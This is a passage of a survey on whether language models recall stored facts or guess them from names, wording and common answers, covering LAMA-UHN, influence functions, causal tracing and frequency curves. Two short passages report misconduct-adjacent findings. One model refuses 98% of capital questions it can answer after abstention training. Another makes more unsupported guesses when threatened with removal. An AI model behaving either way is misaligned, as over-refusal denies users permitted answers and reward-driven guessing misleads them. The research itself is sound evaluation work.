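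In a test on 50 passages, these scores correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, which required a separate training run for each passage. For the largest OPT and Llama models in the study, the method reclassified between 55% and 90% of the passages that an older definition counted as memorized. Many of the passages ending in a name ended with a well-known politician, celebrity or country. A model must have learned those names from somewhere, so not all of these passages are cases of inference. The result shows that the model didn't need the particular opening to produce the ending.

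The method doesn't separate Halvorsen's two facts well. "14 March" is very unlikely after a random opening, so the ratio for the birthday is high, as it should be. But "Norwegian" is also unlikely after a random opening and very likely after the name Halvorsen, so its ratio could be high even if the model inferred the nationality from the name. A better comparison would use openings about other people with Norwegian names. If "Norwegian" were just as likely after those, the biography would have added little.

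### Tracing answers back to training documents

Researchers can estimate the effect of removing a training document without retraining the model. An *influence function* calculates how slightly changing the document's weight in training would alter the model's parameters, and how those changes would alter the probability of an answer. Documents with high scores made the answer more likely.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, which involved simple arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations. For each question, they ranked five million documents from the training data by influence and searched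 the top 500 for the answer:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 (%) | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55 | 7.4 |
| 35 billion parameters | 30 | 0 |

For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often explained a method instead. Formulas or program code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, since they all require the same procedure. Factual questions mostly shared no such documents, as one would expect if each answer depended on its own sources.

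The five million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the most important documents for the mathematical questions might have been missing. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely. They found worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions elsewhere in the sample, but those documents weren't among the most influential. Sampling is a bigger problem for the factual questions. For the larger model, the 500 most influential documents contained no answer to 70% of them, but this doesn't show that the model inferred those answers. The document that stated the fact may not have been in the sample, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that each model got half of them wrong.

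Ruis and colleagues compared facts with calculations, but their method could also be applied to Halvorsen's birthday and nationality. Ideally, it would rank her own biography highly for the birthday, and articles about other Norwegians with similar names highly for the nationality. Influence functions may not be accurate enough for this. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions on models for which they knew which texts contained the relevant fact or grammatical pattern. The texts with high influence were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. A ranking is therefore better evidence about a large set of questions than about one answer.

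When a model's training data is public, a simpler check is to search the data for the fact. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. It compared multiple-choice questions written from passages in the training data with questions about events after the models' release. Random guessing among the four options would give 25% accuracy.

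| Questions for the 32-billion-parameter model | Right (%) |
|---|---|
| Facts from the training data | 80–83 |
| Facts about subjects that appear once in the training data | 68 |
| Events after the model's release | 44 |
| School mathematics problems from the training data | 90 |
| Similar mathematics problems not in the training data | 88 |

Seeing the material in training made a large difference for facts and almost none for mathematics, which agrees with Ruis and colleagues' findings. The model can't have memorized events that had not yet happened, and the researchers had removed every question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly without the options. The part of its 44% score above the 25% expected from guessing must therefore come from inference, probably helped by implausible options.

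When a fact is in the training data, it is harder to tell whether the model recalled it or inferred it. Ye and colleagues call a right answer to such a question "robust memorization", but a model can infer an answer even if the training data contains it. Subtracting 44% from 80% would not give the share that the model recalled, because the two sets of questions cover different subjects and the later events were selected more strictly. Searching for exact names can also miss text that mentions a subject in other words.

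### Who can use each method

These methods differ mainly in how much access they require:

| Method | What it requires | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual memorization | The training data and many training runs | Developers, and researchers working with small models |
| Unintended memorization | Probabilities from the model and from a reference model that has not stored the fact | Anyone who can get both |
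| Tiwari and colleagues' ratio | Probabilities and a sample of text like the training data | Researchers with access to a suitable model |
| Sorting reproduced text | The model's output and a searchable copy of its training data | Researchers working with fully open models |
| Influence functions | The parameters, the training data and a great deal of computing | Developers, and well-equipped researchers working with fully open models |
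| Searching the training data for the fact | A searchable copy of the training data | Anyone, for fully open models |

Most of these methods require a model's training data as well as its parameters, and many developers release only the parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer family of fully open models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, whose developers also released the training data, so researchers can trace the models' answers and written reasoning back to it. Results from such models may not apply to much larger commercial ones. Ruis and colleagues could study Cohere's training data partly because several of them worked there, and outsiders can't fully repeat their analysis.

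Researchers with access to the parameters can also trace a model's internal computation as it answers. But someone who can see only a commercial model's answers can't use any of the methods in the table and has to rely on choosing suitable questions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a model is unlikely to arrive at a personal identifier or a long passage of text by reasoning or luck. The same is largely true of Halvorsen's birthday, but not of her nationality.

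## Correct answers that come from guessing

Choosing questions that are hard to guess requires knowing what makes an answer easy to guess. Sometimes the question contains the answer, as when it asks which company makes the Fiat Multipla. Sometimes a name suggests the answer, as "Jean" suggests French. And for some types of question, one answer is so common that a model can score well by always giving it.

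The *guess rate* is the share of questions that a model would get right without having stored the specific facts. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *BERT-kNN*, came close to measuring it for BERT. They collected 34,637 facts from Wikipedia pages that first appeared between January and May 2020, after BERT's training. BERT got 18.8% of them right, compared with 29.1% of the Wikidata facts in LAMA. If the two sets were equally easy to guess, guessing could account for almost two thirds of BERT's LAMA score. The comparison is rough, because the newer facts cover fewer relations and a new page can describe someone whom older pages already mentioned.

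Much of the research on guessing used BERT, GPT-2 or Llama 2, which are now old. Their scores don't show how current models perform, but the methods still work on newer models.

### Removing questions with helpful names

Poerner and colleagues used two filters to delete LAMA questions that a model could answer from the subject's name. They called the resulting harder version LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names".

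The first deletes a question if the subject's name contains the answer, as "Apple Watch" contains "Apple". It removed 12% of all questions, but 81% of those about manufacturers and 75% of those about what something is named after. One of the deleted questions was what Christmas Island is named after.

The second filter deals with people's names, which can hint at an answer without containing it. Poerner and colleagues tested which names BERT itself associates with a language or place. For Jean Marais, they had it complete the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language", and then the same sentence with "Marais". If French was among BERT's three most likely words for either name, they deleted the question about Marais's native language. For nationalities and for places of birth and death, they used sentences about countries or cities instead. The filters removed 58% of the native-language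 questions. The question about Tommy Nilsson was deleted because BERT's top prediction for "Nilsson" was Swedish, although Swedish was not among its top three for "Tommy".

A lower score on the remaining questions could mean that they are harder in general. To check this, Poerner and colleagues also tested a modified version of BERT. BERT converts each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. The researchers replaced the vectors for "Jean" and "Marais" with a single vector for the actor, which a separate program had computed from Wikipedia's text and links. This version had information about the actor but not the spelling of his name. A third version received both the name and the actor's vector.

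| Questions | BERT-base with names (%) | With entity vectors instead (%) | With both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LAMA | 29.2 | 29.1 | 36.2 |
| After the first filter | 22.3 | 29.2 | 32.6 |
| After both filters (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2 | 28.2 | 31.1 |

Ordinary BERT lost nearly a third of its score, while the version without names lost almost nothing. The remaining questions were therefore not much harder in general, so most of BERT's drop must have come from losing the clues in the names. But the entity vectors added information from Wikipedia, so the 28.2% doesn't measure what BERT itself had stored.

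The effect differed greatly between relations:

| Relation | Questions before and after filtering | BERT-base with names (%) | With entity vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named after | 645 → 160 | 61.6 → 5.0 | 8.8 → 10.0 |
| Manufacturer | 982 → 191 | 85.6 → 31.4 | 41.6 → 42.9 |
| Native language | 977 → 415 | 72.2 → 45.8 | 85.8 → 81.9 |
| Place of birth | 2,937 → 2,451 | 14.9 → 5.9 | 16.2 → 9.4 |
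| Date of birth | 1,825 → 1,825 | 1.6 → 1.6 | 1.5 → 1.5 |

The filters removed no questions about dates of birth, since no name contains or suggests a date. For places of birth, even the version without names lost a good part of its score. The second filter probably removed some questions that were easier for another reason, such as the answer being a large city.

LAMA-UHN also leaves out facts that BERT could guess but may also have stored. Its score is therefore the share of hard-to-guess facts that a model gets right, not the share of all facts it has stored. The second filter is also specific to BERT. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024) tested Llama 3 and other newer models on questions made by extending and rewording LAMA-UHN. A surname that did not help BERT guess may be an obvious clue for Llama 3, so an evaluator should repeat the second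 filter with each new model.

### Giving the commonest answer

With helpful names removed, a model can still score well by guessing the most common answer. According to Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, the answer to 60% of the native-language questions is French, and the answer to 72% of the questions about continents is Antarctica. Always answering "French" would get about 60% on native languages, which makes BERT's 72.2% less impressive.

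Zhong and colleagues also report that BERT-base scored 21.8% on average on LAMA-UHN's Wikidata questions, which leave out the helpful names. This is slightly worse than the 23.8% a method would get by ignoring the subject and always choosing the most common answer for each relation.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, removed the advantage of common answers by building a new test, WIKI-UNI. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA's Wikidata part and is about the same size, but within each relation every answer is correct equally often. They compared BERT-large's results on the two:

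| | LAMA (%) | WIKI-UNI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the five commonest right answers | 48.03 | 7.78 |
| Questions to which BERT gave one of its own five commonest answers | 57.93 | 52.18 |
| Questions that BERT got right | 30.36 | 16.47 |

The right answers were now spread evenly, but BERT kept giving the same few answers to about half of the questions. Its precision, meaning the share it got right, fell by almost half.

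To find out where these favourite answers came from, Cao and colleagues hid the subject. In "Steve Jobs was born in", for example, they blanked out "Steve Jobs" as well as the birthplace, so that only the wording "was born in" could influence BERT's prediction. They then compared the words BERT rated as likely with its answers about WIKI-UNI's actual subjects. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. BERT's answers seemed to be based on the places that usually follow "was born in", with some adjustment for the subject. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing".

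This explains why, when other researchers searched for wordings that raised BERT's score on LAMA, some of the best ones were about the wrong fact. In prompts about where people had worked, changing "used to work in" to "was born in" raised BERT-large's score from 11.0% to 40.3%. The new wording made BERT more likely to predict places that were common answers in the test, without helping it recall where anyone worked.

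The drop on WIKI-UNI may overstate how much of BERT's original score came from guessing. Evening out the answers means including a larger share of rare ones, which probably appeared less often in BERT's training data, so BERT was less likely to have stored them. BERT also scored far above the 1.68% it would get on WIKI-UNI by always giving the same answer, so it did use the subject. But WIKI-UNI doesn't show whether BERT used stored facts about the subject or just clues in the subject's name.

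Zhong and colleagues tested how well such clues predict answers without a language model. They trained a simple classifier on Wikidata facts that weren't in LAMA, so that it learned which words in a subject's name tend to go with which answers. For example, it learned that an organization with "football" in its name usually belongs to FIFA. The classifier scored 24.6% on LAMA, while BERT-base scored 31.1%.

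They also tested methods that use example facts to automatically reword a question so that a model gives more right answers. One method got correct answers even from a network whose parameters were random numbers. Such a network can't have stored any facts, so the method must have learned patterns from the examples and built them into the wording. Zhong and colleagues warn that optimizing a model in this way can turn into "stereotype-learning".

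Finally, they divided LAMA into 10,546 easy facts, which at least one of three models could predict from the example facts, and 23,493 hard ones, which none of the three could. With the original wordings, BERT-base got 41.5% of the easy facts right and 24.3% of the hard ones. The score on the hard facts is better evidence of stored facts, but a better model might still have guessed some that these three missed.

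### What happens inside a model when it guesses

Saynova and colleagues found their 510 doubtful facts among 1,209 from the CounterFact dataset. They checked GPT-2 XL's correct answers for the same two influences, names and wording. To test the wording, they replaced the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and checked whether GPT-2 XL still gave the same answer a high probability. The wording could explain 335 of the answers, the name 155, and both together 20. Some sentences gave the answer away, such as one about a person who "professionally plays the sport of ice", which almost anyone would complete with "hockey".

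Of the other 699 facts, many were about subjects so obscure that GPT-2 XL had probably not memorized them. That left 478 facts, about 40%, that it may have recalled. These numbers could be too high or too low, because the checks show only that a model could have used a clue, and they miss some clues.

Saynova and colleagues then developed PRISM, a method for building a dataset that separates different ways of arriving at an answer. The method sorts a model's completions into four scenarios. A completion counts as confident if it is among the model's three most likely words for at least five wordings of the same question.

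| Scenario | How they chose the cases | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Ordinary Wikipedia sentences, cut off where no fact is needed | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" |
| Guesswork | Little-known subjects, with an answer that appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (it was Berlin) |
| Heuristics | Invented subjects, with a confident answer that one clue can explain | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
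| Exact fact recall | Well-known subjects, with a confident and correct answer that no detected clue explains | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as assuming that someone with a Japanese name is Japanese. To study such guesses, Saynova and colleagues used a name generator to create 1,000 fantasy names and 200 names each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese style, and checked that no one in Wikidata had them. A model can't have stored a fact about a person who doesn't exist, so a confident answer must come from something else. GPT-2 XL answered that Olre Hellspirit was from Hell. It also answered that Balo Windhair was a Canadian citizen, apparently because of the prompt's wording, since the name doesn't suggest a country.

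A model can still draw on memory when a name is invented. GPT-2 XL gave philosophy as the field of the fictional Nina Schopenhauer, probably because it had memorized that Arthur Schopenhauer was a philosopher.

Next, they used causal tracing to look for differences inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers, called a state, for every token. Causal tracing has three steps:

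1. Run the model on a sentence such as "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" and note the probability of "Singapore".
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Thomas Ong", which usually makes the probability fall.
3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring a different part of the model's states to its original values, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If restoring a state brings back much of the probability, that state was important for the answer. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used this method on GPT-2 XL and found that the middle layers were especially important at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Ong". They concluded that the model looks up stored facts there.

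Saynova and colleagues found this pattern clearly only for exact recall. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the end of the sentence mattered most. For heuristics, no single place was decisive. Llama 2 gave similar results. But when the researchers averaged over equal numbers of recall, heuristics and guesswork cases, the result again showed Meng and colleagues' pattern, although two thirds of the cases didn't show it clearly on their own. Someone who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the model had recalled all the answers.

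In another experiment, Saynova and colleagues stopped information from passing between the subject and the end of the sentence. This reduced the probability of the answer by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text, but made little difference for heuristics. That last result is odd for answers that depend on a name, and the researchers say it needs further study.

These results suggest that recall and guessing involve different processes, but part of the difference may come from how familiar the name is, because PRISM's recall cases are all about well-known subjects and its heuristics cases are all about invented ones. A cleaner comparison would need cases where the model guesses about well-known people. The method also isn't accurate enough to classify individual answers reliably. A small network that Saynova and colleagues trained to identify the scenario from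 the tracing results was right between 72% and 78% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### Name clues in newer models

Newer models can tell much more from a name than BERT could. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, thousands of names and asked it to choose among 99 nationalities. It was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 48.1% for the best of six models that Inoshita trained on about 60,000 other names. GPT-4.1-mini may know more about names, but these names belong to real people, so it may also have memorized some of their nationalities. The 75.9% is therefore an upper estimate of how well it can guess.

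Recall is a less likely explanation for the results in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026). Dasanaike took 10,000 people from Florida's voter register, which isn't freely available online, with equal numbers who described themselves as White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. Given only the full name, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose the right group for 82.8% of them, compared with 25% for random guessing. Given only the surname, it was right for 69.7%. Few of these voters can be famous enough for the model to have stored facts about them, so nearly all of the accuracy must come from general associations between names and ethnic groups.

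Newer language models may fall back on common answers less than BERT did. *NameBERT* (2026) looked at 1,041 questions from SimpleQA whose answer is a person's name. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 33.6% right. The mix of nationalities among its wrong names was close to the mix among the right ones, whereas a model that fell back on common answers might be expected to replace forgotten Japanese names with English ones. This comparison covers only the totals, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o chose a name of the right nationality for each question. Even if it did, knowing that a person is Japanese leaves a huge number of possible names.

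A model that can guess from a name may not always do so. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three models from 2026 on short texts without personal details, such as one saying that someone had recently joined a choir. They told the models to use only the text and to answer "cannot determine" if it didn't contain the information. The texts used the names of 995 famous people and, for comparison, made-up names. For the made-up names, no model ever gave the occupation, age group or country that Wang and Song were looking for. These names came from the same regions as the real ones, so a model that guessed countries from names would have got many of them right.

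With gender, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an answer for about 17% of the made-up names and Gemini 3.8 Flash for about 10%, although the texts didn't mention gender. GPT-5.6 Luna gave one for about 32% of all names, famous and made-up, and its rate rose to about 50% when Wang and Song added a warning that they would remove inaccurate annotators from the project. How often a model guesses therefore depends partly on what the instructions seem to reward.

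In a separate test, Wang and Song showed the models each name on its own, asked whether they recognized the person and told them not to guess. The models answered yes for between 5% and 20% of the made-up names. Some of these answers may be correct, because the researchers excluded only the names of notable people. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't rely on a model's answers about whom it recognizes.

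### Whether a good guess counts as knowledge

A model that correctly answers "French" for Jean Marais because of his first name has used real evidence, but researchers disagree about whether it knows the answer.

One argument for counting such answers is that inference from incomplete evidence is useful. Social scientists who study voting often have only names and addresses, and they use statistical methods to estimate ethnicity from them. In Dasanaike's Florida sample, the standard method in the United States correctly identified 48.8% of the Black voters, while Gemini 3 Flash, given the name and county, identified 81.7%. For India, its estimates of the Hindu and Muslim shares of the electorate were within half a percentage point of the census. Ignoring the information in names would make this research worse. Names can also help a model that has other information. In Poerner and colleagues'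 experiment, the version of BERT with both names and entity vectors did best, even on LAMA-UHN.

The argument against counting these guesses as knowledge is that they fail for people who don't fit the pattern. Poerner and colleagues accept that guessing from names is a good way to score well on LAMA, but they don't count it as factual knowledge. Saynova and colleagues consider heuristics unreliable, and cite a 2024 paper by Fierro and colleagues for the view, common among scholars of knowledge, that a lucky guess doesn't count as knowledge.

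Dasanaike's own results show that the accuracy of guessing can vary widely. He asked Gemini 3 Flash to sort Lebanese voters into seven religious groups. It correctly classified 97.4% of the Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but only 12.2% of the Roman Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. Choosing a group at random would have been correct 14.3% of the time.

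Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a test asks for the native languages of 100 people, 90 of whom speak the language their name suggests. A model that only guesses from names gets those 90 right and all ten exceptions wrong. Another model has stored half of the facts, regardless of the name, and abstains on the rest. It gets 50 right, including about five of the exceptions. The first model has higher accuracy, but it gives the wrong answer for people like Daniel Ceccaldi, whose names suggest the wrong language.

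Guesses also add the least information where they are most often correct. Someone who asks what Jean Marais's native language was can usually see that the name is French, and wants to know whether the obvious guess is correct. A model that makes the same guess can't tell them. If Marais had grown up speaking Dutch, that model would still have answered "French", while a model that had stored the fact from a reliable source would probably have answered "Dutch".

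This objection applies only to inference from unreliable clues. A model that works out an ISBN's check digit also infers its answer, but the rule has no exceptions, and the model would give a different result if one of the other digits were different. It therefore makes sense to say that the model knows the check digit. A name is a less reliable clue because the link between name and language is only a tendency.

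Whether an answer is good also depends on the task. In Wang and Song's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes gave a famous person's occupation although the text didn't mention it. Nearly all the details it added this way were true of the famous person, but the task was to record what the text said. Wang and Song call such answers "factually correct but methodologically invalid". That description also fits correct guesses in a test of stored facts.

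For someone who just wants an answer, much of the disagreement disappears if the model makes clear that it is guessing. An answer like "Probably French, judging by the name" is useful and honest, and the reader can see that it needs checking.

Mistakes from guessing are also harder to catch by asking a second model. If two models have failed to store different facts, one can often correct the other. But if both guess from the name, both will answer "Italian" for Ceccaldi, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look more reliable.

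## How often a fact appears in training and how well models recall it

A model that guesses from names should do about as well on obscure people as on famous ones, since it doesn't need to have read about them, while a model that recalls stored facts should do much better on the famous ones. If an evaluator plots accuracy against *fact frequency*, the number of times the training text states a fact, the line should rise steeply for arbitrary facts and stay roughly flat for derivable ones. The plot requires only the model's answers and estimated fact frequencies, so the method also works for commercial models.

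### How guessing flattens the slope

Let s be the probability that a model has stored a fact and can recall it, and let g be the guess rate for that kind of question. If the model guesses whenever recall fails, then:

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × g

Suppose that s rises from 5% for rare facts to 80% for frequent ones:

| Question | Guess rate | Accuracy on rare facts (%) | Accuracy on frequent facts (%) |
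|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 1 in 365 | 5 | 80 |
| Nationality of someone with a telling name | 90% | 90.5 | 98 |
| Last digit of an ISBN, given the other twelve | 100% | 100 | 100 |

The model recalls the same share of facts in every row. Accuracy rises less where guessing is easier, because recalling a fact improves the score only if the model would otherwise have guessed wrong. A nearly flat line for nationalities therefore doesn't mean the model has stored none of them.

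A flat line near zero means that the model can neither recall the facts nor guess them, while one near 100% could mean that the facts are easy to guess or that the model has stored nearly all of them, however rare. The formula also assumes that rare and frequent facts are equally easy to guess, which isn't true of every kind of question.

### Counting documents that name both subject and answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made one of the first large measurements in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used entity-linking software, which matches names in a text to entries in a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core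 machine.

A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues manually checked one document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of 30 documents may therefore include only about ten that state the fact.

Although the counts were rough, accuracy clearly rose with the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

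To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered another set of questions when given the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, so questions about rare facts weren't harder to answer from a text. This doesn't show that they were equally easy to guess without one.

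Stronger evidence comes from retraining. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency range, deleted every document that named both the subject and the answer of any of these questions, and trained a second model on the rest. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few such documents, but the second model did clearly worse than the first on questions that originally had many, so much of the first model's accuracy on these must have come from the deleted documents. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection and shortened the second model's training, but these changes made the model only slightly worse overall.

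This experiment could also have helped to measure guessing. Any questions the second model still answered correctly, it answered without training on a document that the software had linked to both subject and answer. But Kandpal and colleagues reported the results by frequency, not by kind of question, so nationalities and birthdays would be in the same average. They also discarded questions with a count of zero because those were probably linking errors. Their curve therefore lacks the point where accuracy would equal the guess rate.

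### PopQA and the relation without a slope

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) separated questions by type. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata facts, covering 16 relations such as author, director, religion and country. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the researchers estimated how often each subject appeared in that text from the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

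For almost every relation, the models were more often right about popular subjects. The correlation between a right answer and the logarithm of page views was about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters and roughly 0.4 for the largest model, GPT-3 davinci-003. Larger models tended to show strong correlations on questions about authors, directors and occupations, where accuracy was fairly low.

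The exception was "country", where accuracy was high but none of the models did better on popular subjects than on obscure ones. They more likely guessed many of the countries from names than stored nearly all of them, since the same models often couldn't name the director of an obscure film. One of GPT-3's mistakes fits this explanation. Asked "In what country is Pierre?", it answered France, but the question was about the city in South Dakota.

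On the 4,000 PopQA questions with the least popular subjects, Mallen and colleagues found that two GPT-Neo models, with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, got 15% and 16% right, and davinci-003 got 19%. They concluded that larger models had improved mainly on popular facts. These scores may overstate how well the models recall rare arbitrary facts, because PopQA includes relations that are easy to guess, such as country and colour (for which models often answered "red"), as well as harder ones such as author and director.

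### The slope in newer models

BLOOM, GPT-Neo and GPT-3 date from 2020 to 2022, so their scores are out of date. Newer models recall far more facts, but most still do better on popular subjects.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts chosen to be hard to guess. Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 84% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and about 60% of those from the least viewed fifth. Most of this gap came from facts that the model could complete in their original passage but not recall when asked about them, so the gap partly measures how easily a model recalls what it has stored.

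*Beyond Questions* (2026) measured what share of the reference facts about a subject a model produced. It sampled 200 subjects at each of three levels of popularity, which it estimated from the number of statements about the subject in Wikidata:

| Model | Low popularity (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5 | 5.9 | 8.1 |

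Llama 4 Scout produced few of the facts about anyone, popular or not, so its line is almost flat. The line is too low for guessing to explain its flatness. An evaluator who looked only at the slope might wrongly conclude that these facts were derivable.

For references to scholarly works, which are largely arbitrary, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted a formula. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad ones with millions of published works to narrow ones with fewer than 50. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 by how well its details matched a real publication, and found that the average score for a topic roughly followed:

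score = σ(α × log₁₀ P + β × log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, which gives an S-shaped curve. Across 16 models from four families, model size and the number of works on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores. In a simpler straight-line fit, ten times as many works on a topic was associated with a score about 0.08 higher, so models would score about 0.3 higher on a topic with a million works than on one with 100.

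An S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards both ends. A very strong model could therefore show almost no slope even on arbitrary facts, because it recalls nearly all of them.

However, Smith and colleagues' S describes a whole topic, not how often the training text cites a particular paper. The models also chose which references to give, probably famous ones when they could. Part of the slope may come from chance, since an invented title is more likely to resemble a real one in a field with millions of papers.

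Models trained to abstain can also refuse questions they are able to answer correctly. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to say "I don't know" when unsure, using another model as a strict judge of its answers. The judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, Llama refused 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly, including those about the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

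In a plot of accuracy, these refusals would look like failures to recall very frequent facts, so an evaluator should plot abstentions separately or also test the model with an instruction to always answer.

### Page views and training counts

Page views measure how many people look something up, which can differ from how often a model has read about it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared the two for 2,000 people, places, organizations, works of art and products. They counted how often each name appeared in OLMo 3's public training text, which contains 7.4 trillion tokens. The average rank correlation between these counts and page views was 0.76. Among the 200 rarest subjects of each type, the average was only 0.10, and among the rarest people the correlation was zero.

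The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Mozafari and colleagues selected only the 200 rarest and 200 most frequent subjects of each type from a larger sample, which tends to raise the overall correlation. Comparing only rare subjects tends to lower it, because their counts differ less. Even so, page views can separate famous subjects from obscure ones but seem almost useless for ranking the obscure ones.

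Random errors in estimated frequencies usually make the slope of recall against frequency look flatter than it is. Using page views to estimate frequency can therefore make an arbitrary kind of fact look more derivable, especially among rare facts.

Tools that search open training data reduce this problem. Infini-gram, which Mozafari and colleagues used, indexes trillions of tokens so that researchers can count how often any sequence of words appears. Indexing OLMo 3's training text took a week on 16 large computers and used about 100 terabytes of storage, but each count afterwards is quick. Ye and colleagues searched all of OLMo 2's training mix for exact matches, which let them find subjects that appear only once.

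Exact matching also produces errors, because different things can share a name and one thing can have several. "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal, and an article about the team may also call it "the Bills" or "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labels mentions in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions, with the entity they refer to. As searches retrieved more passages for each entity, the share that were about it stayed above 97% when the search used these labels. It fell to 84% when the search used the full name, and to 27% when it used every alias and ignored capitalization.

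Gottesman and colleagues also trained models with up to a billion parameters on this labelled text and tested them on PopQA. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than page views or the separate counts for the subject and the answer. This supports Kandpal and colleagues' way of counting. Labelling OLMo 3's training text in the same way would be very expensive, because it is about 2,000 times as long as the labelled text, which has 3.6 billion tokens.

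When a model's training text is secret, an evaluator can use counts from an open collection instead. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same TriviaQA questions in five collections, and the rank correlations between the counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in one large English collection is therefore usually rare in others.

A name can appear often in training text even if a particular fact about it rarely does. Thousands of match reports may mention a footballer without giving the player's birthday. Kandpal and colleagues found that when subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents containing either one no longer correlated with accuracy. *MemoReason* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It tested whether familiar names helped a version of OLMo 3 answer questions about 100 documents, using the real names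 once and fictitious ones once. The difference in accuracy had no clear relation to how often the real names appeared in the training text.

### Obscure subjects whose names contain the answer

Even with perfect counts, the slope is misleading if rare facts are easier to guess than frequent ones. This happened with EntityQuestions, a set of questions that Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues built to test search systems (*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, 2021). It covers 24 Wikidata relations with up to 1,000 facts each, and includes many obscure subjects, as in "Where was Arve Furset born?"

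When Mallen and colleagues tested language models on questions about capitals, the models did well on the least and most popular subjects but worse on those in between. Many of the obscure subjects were small administrative areas such as the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, whose capital is Marseille. The models could take these answers from the areas' names, but they had probably memorized the capitals of well-known places.

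A single correlation hides such a pattern. For a U-shaped curve, the correlation is negative if most of the questions come from the less popular half and positive if most come from the more popular half. In PopQA, which has more popular subjects, the correlation for capitals was fairly high. An evaluator should therefore plot accuracy for several ranges of frequency. Deleting questions whose subject contains the answer, as Poerner and colleagues did for LAMA, would remove the most obvious cases.

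Guessing can also make accuracy rise with how often a fact appears in training. A model can infer that someone called Halvorsen is probably Norwegian only if enough other people with that name appear in its training text. If the obscure people in a test tend to have names that are rarer in that text, the model will guess their nationalities less accurately, even if it has stored no one's nationality.

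### Facts in other words and other languages

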